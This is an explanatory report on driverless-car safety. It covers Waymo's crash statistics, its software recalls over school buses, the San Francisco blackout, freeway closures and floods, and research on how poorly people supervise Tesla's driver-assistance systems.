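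The other comparisons don't account for Waymo's cars being newer than average, so some of the benefit might come from better brakes and standard safety features. The second study also compared Waymo with recent models only, and Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Better cars therefore explain very little of the difference. As NBC Bay Area noted, Waymo co-wrote the research, so it isn't an independent check like the IIHS study.

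### Deaths

None of these studies shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is 3. So a fleet that drives 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is lower than *r*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

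The earlier estimate of nearly 300 million miles used the national death rate, but the IIHS data more closely match the streets Waymo uses. Human drivers there were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about double the national death rate, partly because every vehicle in a fatal crash is counted and partly because freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile, are excluded. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

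Waymo has driven twice that far, but at least three people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw him in front of another car. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). EVwire reports that the Waymo was empty.

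In each crash, a human driver or rider made the first contact. The crashes still count toward Waymo's rate because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who did nothing wrong. Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet needs to cover before it can show a lower rate than human drivers.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a lower rate than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
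| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

The Dallas crash happened after June 2026. If the other two were the only ones before then, Waymo needed 286 million miles for a usable comparison and had driven 271 million. It was adding nearly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it should reach that total soon.

It would show only that the rate is lower, though, not by how much. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. By then the fleet would be running very different software. Jang similarly argues that when pricing insurance, older miles are less useful for estimating the current risk because each new release changes the driver.

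Simulations can fill part of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they only test the software on mistakes that people make, and it might cause deaths in ways that no human driver would.

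### Gaps in the data

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some crashes that its cars may contribute to without being hit. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The crash doesn't appear in Waymo's figures because its benchmark excludes freeways and it counts only crashes in which something touches its car. The same contact rule applies to human drivers in police records, so it is fair as long as people and machines cause such crashes equally often. They may not, since stopping in a bad place is the mistake Understanding AI found most often in Waymo's cars.

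Empty cars also make Waymo look better on injuries. About half of the Waymos in the crashes IIHS studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes involving driverless and human-driven cars injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole improvement, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags have also fallen by 82 percent.

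Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic could cancel out some of the benefit. On Waymo's figures, though, its taxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries increased.

Waymo's safety in new cities is also uncertain. None of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. Jang estimated how much weight an insurer should give a city's own crash record when setting a price there, with the rest going to the pooled record of all four cities in the study. The city's own record merited a weight of between 12 and 46 percent, even in places where Waymo had been driving for years. In a city Waymo has just entered, an insurer can use only the pooled record and the city's resemblance to the others.

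Other companies' crash records can hardly be compared because the companies don't publish their mileage, and Tesla also removes the description of what happened from its crash reports. The Chinese company Apollo Go did announce in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe.

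### Testing before deployment

A crash record is also available only after the cars have shared the road with the public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the University of Michigan, want independent testers to examine driverless cars first. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* proposes a two-part exam, which the team has tried out at Mcity, the university's test track.

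The first part resembles a driving test. The car has to show 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic or stopping for someone who steps into the road. Testers repeat each one at different levels of difficulty, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once.

The second part puts the car in simulated traffic to estimate how often it crashes. Crashes are so rare that a realistic simulation would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving. Liu and colleagues therefore make the simulated drivers around the car behave dangerously far more often than real drivers do, and scale the results back to match. If a reckless lane change is made 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, each crash it leads to counts as a thousandth of a crash.

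*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied the exam to Autoware, a free driving system that many researchers use. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 skills. It handled traffic lights and cars cutting in, but hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases that involved crossing outside a crosswalk. In simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

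The testers told the software exactly where everything was, so these were failures of judgement rather than perception. In one kind of crash, Autoware had the right of way at a roundabout and kept going even though another driver clearly wasn't going to stop. The exam also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed it.

Liu and colleagues also ran ten track trials with a Tesla, using a robotic dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed them all. We can't learn much about its crash rate from ten trials at about 20 mph. They didn't test a Waymo, so nobody yet knows whether a good score on this exam predicts a good record on the road. The exam can at least identify a very bad driver before it drives on public roads.

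### When is it safe enough?

The best-known argument for deploying driverless cars early comes from RAND. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared two policies across hundreds of possible futures. One allowed the cars onto the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly every case, and in some cases hundreds of thousands more. Slightly safer cars prevent some deaths immediately, and their time on the road helps engineers improve them sooner.

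The argument depends on the cars being 10 percent safer at the start, which is very hard to establish. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive billions of miles to prove so small a reduction in deaths. The argument also assumes that people will tolerate crashes for long enough that the cars can go on to save lives. Uber and Cruise both ended their driverless programmes after a single notorious crash.

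Waymo hardly needs the RAND argument on the streets it already serves. Its 80 percent drop in injury crashes is far beyond the 10 percent in the RAND model, and keeping its cars off those streets would almost certainly mean more people getting hurt. The argument matters more for companies that have yet to publish a crash rate, but without one, nobody can check whether their cars meet the 10 percent.

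Some critics think the money and attention should go elsewhere. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if robotaxis prove safer. Waymo replies that society doesn't have to choose, because private investors are paying for its cars. That is a reasonable reply about money, but city councils also have limited time to spend on road safety.

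Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), and in later work with the law professor William Widen, that a lower average crash rate is necessary but not sufficient. He says the cars must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. He also expects companies to follow recognised safety engineering standards and to deal with dangerous patterns of behaviour even when the overall crash rate is low. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

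Most of the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars do not shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's own figures show large drops in injuries to both groups. The IIHS study found no drop in crashes with cyclists, but its data included only three such crashes.

Negligent driving is a more serious problem for Waymo, because it doesn't show up in a crash rate. Waymo had to recall its software after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A fleet can do that many times without hitting anyone, so its crash rate stays the same.

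## Waymo in unusual conditions: school buses, a blackout and closed freeway lanes

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut and entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Most of these incidents caused no known collision, but they led to software recalls, a federal inquiry that remains open and a ban on driverless Waymos on California's freeways.

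A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that describes a safety defect in a vehicle's software and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so nobody has to take a car to a garage. It has sometimes finished the repair before filing the notice.

### Driving past the stop arm

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On most roads, traffic in both directions must stop and wait until the arm folds back. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where approaching drivers can't see them. If a child steps out five metres ahead of a car doing 20 mph, the car covers that distance in just over half a second, so even a computer that braked instantly might not stop in time.

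On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month because of a media report. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

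Waymo explained the fault in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It came from two useful features. One keeps the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which for Waymo include public and school buses. If a taxi is blocking a bus that needs to pull out, the taxi should move. The other predicts what nearby drivers and other people intend to do. Waymo changed its prediction method in a software release dated 20 August 2025 and deployed it widely across the fleet in mid-September.

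After that release, Waymo's cars still correctly stopped or slowed down for a school bus with its stop arm out. But while a car was yielding, the new predictions sometimes caused it to calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The instruction to make way for priority vehicles then outweighed the instruction to stay put, and the car drove on with the arm still out. Waymo's cars had followed the instruction to make way for some time without doing this, presumably because the older software predicted that a stopped school bus would stay where it was.

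Software engineers call an update that breaks something that used to work a regression. Regressions are hard to catch. An engineer who tested the new predictions in isolation might well have found them better than the old ones, and the priority-vehicle feature hadn't changed. Engineers usually guard against regressions by replaying old situations with every new release, but a replay that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have missed this fault.

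Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in these incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, staying stopped for a school bus takes precedence over clearing the way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

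The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which surveys bus drivers, estimates that motorists illegally pass school buses around 40 million times a year, or roughly 12 times for every million miles Americans drive. Waymo's 12 citations came over about 18 million miles. These figures aren't really comparable, because bus drivers count every car they see pass illegally and most of those motorists never get a citation. But Waymo's cars may well have done this less often than people do, even with the fault.

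Waymo's safety board considered how often humans pass school buses and decided to recall the software anyway, which seems right. Waymo argues that the cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing a bus. That probably makes them less dangerous than a driver looking at a phone, but cameras and lidar can't detect a child hidden by the bus.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Two months after every car had received the fix, a Waymo passed another school bus, this time on a person's advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

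Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, which has two lanes in each direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and only the Waymo had stopped before doing so.

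Remote workers only advise the car, but in this case the advice determined what it did. The car had stopped correctly and would presumably have stayed there if the worker had said "Yes" or not answered.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear why the worker made the mistake. The worker may have had a poor view, or may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that no stop was required. A remote worker also has only seconds to understand a street that a driver would have been watching for some time.

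A worker who wrongly answers "Yes" to the question delays the taxi by perhaps half a minute, but a wrong "No" may send it into the path of a child. One person's "No" therefore seems a weak reason to move. Waymo could require a second worker to agree, or have the car wait until its own cameras detect that the bus's stop arm has folded. Either would cause more unnecessary delays, but at a school bus these are worth accepting to avoid a missed detection.

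NHTSA had already seen that remote workers might be part of the problem. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent nearly six weeks before the Austin incident, it asked Waymo to describe the workers' role when a car encounters a school bus and the criteria they or the car use to decide that it may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during the incidents under investigation.

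Novi is more than 1,000 miles from Austin. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of the company's remote workers are in the Philippines. Distance adds only a fraction of a second to a video feed, which matters little when the car is stopped and waiting for a yes-or-no answer. The workers' training and familiarity with local traffic rules probably matter more.

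### Whether the fix worked

Austin's school district doubted the fix early on. On 20 November 2025 its lawyer wrote that Waymo's cars had committed five violations since the company's letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Some of the cars involved in those five violations may not have had the fix, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But the violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, School Transportation News reported.

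Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo had a reasonable case for refusing. The district wanted it to suspend service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, that could lead to more injuries overall. But a narrower restriction might have met most of the district's concern, such as keeping the cars off particular streets while school buses were stopping there. Waymo later did something similar with roads that were likely to flood.

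On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which reviews whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

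Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports. The lack of citations is encouraging if the cars met many school buses in that time, but the period includes the summer holidays. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the earliest known case of the original fault, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on.

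NHTSA's "most" is also hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA kept investigating for nearly a year after the fix, as Waymo's fleet grew. Most of the incidents could have happened in the longer period even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus. The number of incidents per school bus encountered would settle this. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had met a stopped school bus, but that figure is not public, and Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

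Some of the later incidents may also be unrelated to the original fault. The November fix changed how the car ranks two instructions, so it could not have prevented a worker in Michigan from giving the wrong answer. NHTSA plans to examine the causes of the later incidents as well as the fix. It is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

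### A blackout in San Francisco

Waymo's remote workers faced a different problem on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same.

The cars could handle a dark signal, and mostly they did. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But Waymo had also programmed them to request confirmation from a remote worker in some cases, a precaution from the early days of its service. In a small outage, a few cars send requests and workers answer quickly. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer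 stood in the road.

A made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the cars send five a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises that to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them won't get an answer for another 15 minutes. By then the waiting cars are blocking junctions and creating new problems for the cars behind them.

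Adding a few workers wouldn't help much in a blackout, which puts hundreds of cars in difficulty at once. A company can plan its staffing around an average because cars usually run into difficulty independently. Aurora hopes to have one remote worker look after many trucks, but that also depends on the trucks having problems independently, and a sudden ice storm could affect many of them at once.

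According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, people had to retrieve Waymo's cars by hand at least 63 times, and police, firefighters or other emergency crews moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

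SFCTA also says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", which probably refers to stoppages rather than separate cars. Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of taxis in the city. Waymo's school bus recall that month covered 3,067 vehicles nationwide, and it is unlikely that half of them were in San Francisco. A car that stopped at one dark signal could easily have stopped at the next one too. If all 1,500 stoppages happened at dark signals, there was about one stoppage for every five successful crossings.

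Philip Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company paused the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads that rescuers need.

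A car that stops because it is unsure is usually a minor nuisance, and often safer than one that guesses. But when hundreds stop in the same hour, they block streets. Engineers who test each car separately will miss this danger, because it comes from the number of cars that stop.

Other fleets have stopped in groups for other reasons. In August 2023 about ten cars from Waymo's rival Cruise blocked a street in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network the cars used to reach its staff. In the spring of 2026 scores of Apollo Go's taxis stopped on roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some with passengers inside, and local police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. In each case the cars relied on a shared network, central system or pool of staff, and all lost access to it at once.

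Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request human help. It began sending them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is sensible, since the cars were already designed to follow the rule for dark junctions and could usually handle them without help. The change means fewer human checks, but the Austin incident shows that a human check can also introduce a mistake. Requesting help is worthwhile only when the person is likely to judge the situation better than the car and can answer in time.

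At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. City staff complained that they had once waited almost an hour for a response. Both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. But Waymo declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it has relative to its fleet size, or when it would have more capacity. Without those details, the city can't judge whether another blackout would go better. Waymo reportedly plans to expand from roughly 4,500 cars to 20,000.

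### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, its cars could use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Freeway driving is in some ways simpler than city driving because there are no junctions and almost no pedestrians. Roadworks are the exception, because workers stand a few feet from fast traffic and often only a row of cones marks the area closed to drivers.

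In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, gave its cars better information about planned closures and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it neared where the lanes merged.

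In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the May incidents happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and at other times gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second error could occur when traffic ahead is braking and merging and the lane beyond the cones is empty. Software that selects the path least likely to cause a collision may favour the empty lane, although it is empty only because people are about to work in it.

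The same kind of conflict caused the school bus fault. In both cases the car followed a nearly always sensible instruction, to clear the way for a bus or to avoid a hazard, and broke one that it should almost never break. A programmer could make the more important instruction absolute, but a car that never crossed a line of cones would be stuck when a police officer waved it across one. Engineers therefore must decide which exceptions to allow, and they tend to discover the ones they missed after the cars are on the road.

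Waymo again stopped driving on freeways and began updating its software on 16 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. But three days later, three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

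On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. The ban applies to both Waymo's permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that a department spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones with workers present. The order stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

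Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The same was true of all 11 incidents since October, but that is a very small sample. Even if each incident had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The risk per incident could therefore still be rather high, and a collision at freeway speed with a worker on foot would probably be fatal. Regulators can't rely on Waymo's crash record here either, because its comparison with human drivers doesn't include freeways.

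The order applies only in California, but by 17 November Waymo had stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 the company had halted freeway rides in the state. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

### Police officers and floods

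An encounter with police also contributed to California's order. The day after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind officers running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, explains that in this manoeuvre a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

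Hogan recalls being confused by a traffic break at first but slowing down anyway, because an officer swerving a police car across the road with its lights on plainly didn't want anyone to pass. A driver can understand that without knowing what the manoeuvre is called. Software may have had nothing similar in its training examples, and the empty road beyond the patrol car looks safe to drive on. If a self-driving car gets through, the people working ahead may think the road is closed behind them.

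Waymo's cars also had trouble at junctions where an officer was directing traffic by hand, and sometimes failed to stay stopped. An officer's signal overrides the traffic light, so the car has to recognise the person, decide whether that person has authority and work out which driver each gesture is for. It also has to remember the instruction if a passing truck hides the officer. Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A prankster could easily misdirect a car that obeys anyone in a bright vest, but a car that needs too much proof would hold up traffic at an accident.

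Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had already fixed the software for hand signals when it filed. As of 30 November it was still working on the software for closed lanes and keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

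Waymo had dealt with floods in a similar way that spring. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and it slowed down but kept going. The sensors had worked, but the car's response was wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars off faster roads likely to flood while it developed a permanent remedy.

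| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy when filed or updated |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software, already installed |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; permanent remedy in development |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | New software, installed by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips; software in development |
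| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | New software, already installed |

Narrowing the operating conditions is the more dependable of these remedies, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. It also makes the service less useful, because a trip across Los Angeles or to an airport takes much longer without freeways, and some passengers will presumably go back to human drivers. Bad weather and roadworks sometimes appear without warning, so Waymo can't rely on maps and forecasts alone to avoid them.

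### The same driver in every car

Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in it can appear across the fleet, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects one car. This is why seven Waymo cars made much the same mistake in the Bay Area in a single day. They are more like one driver than seven careless ones, and will keep making the mistake in every city until somebody corrects it.

Shared software also makes correction faster. Waymo installed its school bus fix in every affected car within 12 days of validating it. No campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that quickly. The freeway recalls show the limit of this advantage, because an incomplete fix also goes to every car.

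One precaution is to try each release on a small part of the fleet first. This works well for faults that appear often, but the school bus fault produced only about one citation for every 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had tried the August release on a twentieth of its fleet, those cars would have driven around 100,000 miles a week in total, and the first citation would have taken about 15 weeks on average. Waymo would probably have noticed the fault sooner, because its own monitoring picks up incidents that don't lead to a citation, but a short trial could still easily have missed it.

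Simulation can cover more miles, and Waymo could test each release in thousands of simulated encounters with school buses, cones and police officers, but someone has to think of each situation first or notice it on the road. Outsiders have done much of the noticing. A media report prompted the federal investigation in Atlanta, and a driver's video drew attention to the traffic break on Interstate 280. The bus on East Oltorf Street carried cameras to record vehicles that ignored its stop arms. Rows of cones don't have cameras, so the public usually learns that a car has driven between them only if a witness or Waymo reports it.

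## Tesla's driver assistance: people as supervisors

Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, so Waymo has to prevent their mistakes itself. Tesla has instead sold millions of people cars that do most of the driving while the owner watches and takes over when the car gets something wrong. This let Tesla sell automation long before the software could be trusted to drive alone, but it relies on people to supervise the car, and psychologists have known for decades that people do this kind of job badly.

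### How Tesla divides the driving

Tesla's two main systems are Level 2, so the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, so it can sometimes complete a whole trip without the driver intervening.

A car can only check attention indirectly. For years Autopilot used a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that when the sensor detected no hands, the screen showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A small tug or a tap on the indicator stalk cleared the warning. If the driver did nothing, the alerts became more insistent, and eventually the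 car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

A tug on the wheel shows that a hand is on it, but the driver's eyes may be on a phone. Tesla later began monitoring the driver's face as well, with a camera above the mirror. This is a better check, but a camera can't detect that someone facing the road is thinking about work.

### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same arrangement in factories and on flight decks, where operators had begun to supervise computers instead of controlling the process themselves. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, including emergencies.

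This makes the remaining work harder. Operators who rarely take control lose skill, yet they need more skill than usual when they do take over, because something has already gone wrong. They also don't have a current sense of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to develop that sense, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone may have five seconds.

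Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could keep watching well enough. The evidence came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report each time it moved twice as far as usual. They missed about 16 percent of these double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. Drivers may stay alert longer because a road is more interesting than a blank dial, but an hour on an empty motorway is nearly as monotonous.

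A related problem is automation complacency, in which people who supervise a usually reliable machine stop checking it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Their volunteers carried out two flight tasks by hand while a computer monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82 percent. People who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of them, so the lapses came from having other tasks to do. Phones can distract drivers in the same way, as one did the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. People who approve a series of actions by an AI agent can also stop checking them.

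Suppose, for illustration, that a driver alone misses one hazard in 1,000, and so does the car. If the driver watched just as carefully while the car drove, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one hazard in a million. But if the driver catches only a third of the car's misses, both miss one hazard in 1,500, which isn't much better than the driver alone. If the car misses one in 500 and the driver still catches only a third of those, both miss one in 750, which is worse than having no automation.

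Improving the software may help less than expected, because a car that makes fewer mistakes gives its driver less reason to watch.

### Drivers under observation

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab studied 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

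Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of warnings that escalated past the first reminder fell by 64 percent because the drivers had learned when to nudge the wheel. Around the alerts, they looked away from the road more, did more unrelated things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, so the drop doesn't show that they had become more attentive. The group was small, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

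IIHS also reports on 29 people who drove a Volvo with a similar system. They had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they still ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more with the system on than off. One group did these things more than 30 percent of the time.

Drivers should find it harder to get past a gaze camera with a nudge of the steering wheel. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested gaze cameras in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Each of 45 people made five 25-minute drives through a city, a day or two apart. The car steered and braked by itself and warned anyone who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in any 30. These limits come from current UN rules and Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme.

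The system worked perfectly for 22 of the drivers until the last drive. The other 23 received five alerts in every drive that the system couldn't handle the situation, each giving them four seconds to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, both groups approached a construction barricade behind a 10 km/h sign, and the car continued without slowing or giving any warning. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barricade.

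| | System worked perfectly until then | System had regularly asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Reacted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Got within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Three collisions among 45 people is a poor result for such an obvious obstacle at cycling speed. The delay before the warning may be part of the reason, since someone who looks away just as the car passes the sign gets no warning for 5 seconds and then has 0.79 seconds left to react.

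Drivers whose car had regularly asked for help reacted faster, which fits the 1993 finding that visible unreliability keeps people alert. The difference in near misses, eight against four, could easily be chance. Most participants were young men, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so real drivers might be more careful. On the other hand, participants had used the system for only about two hours before it failed, while a Tesla owner may use one for years.

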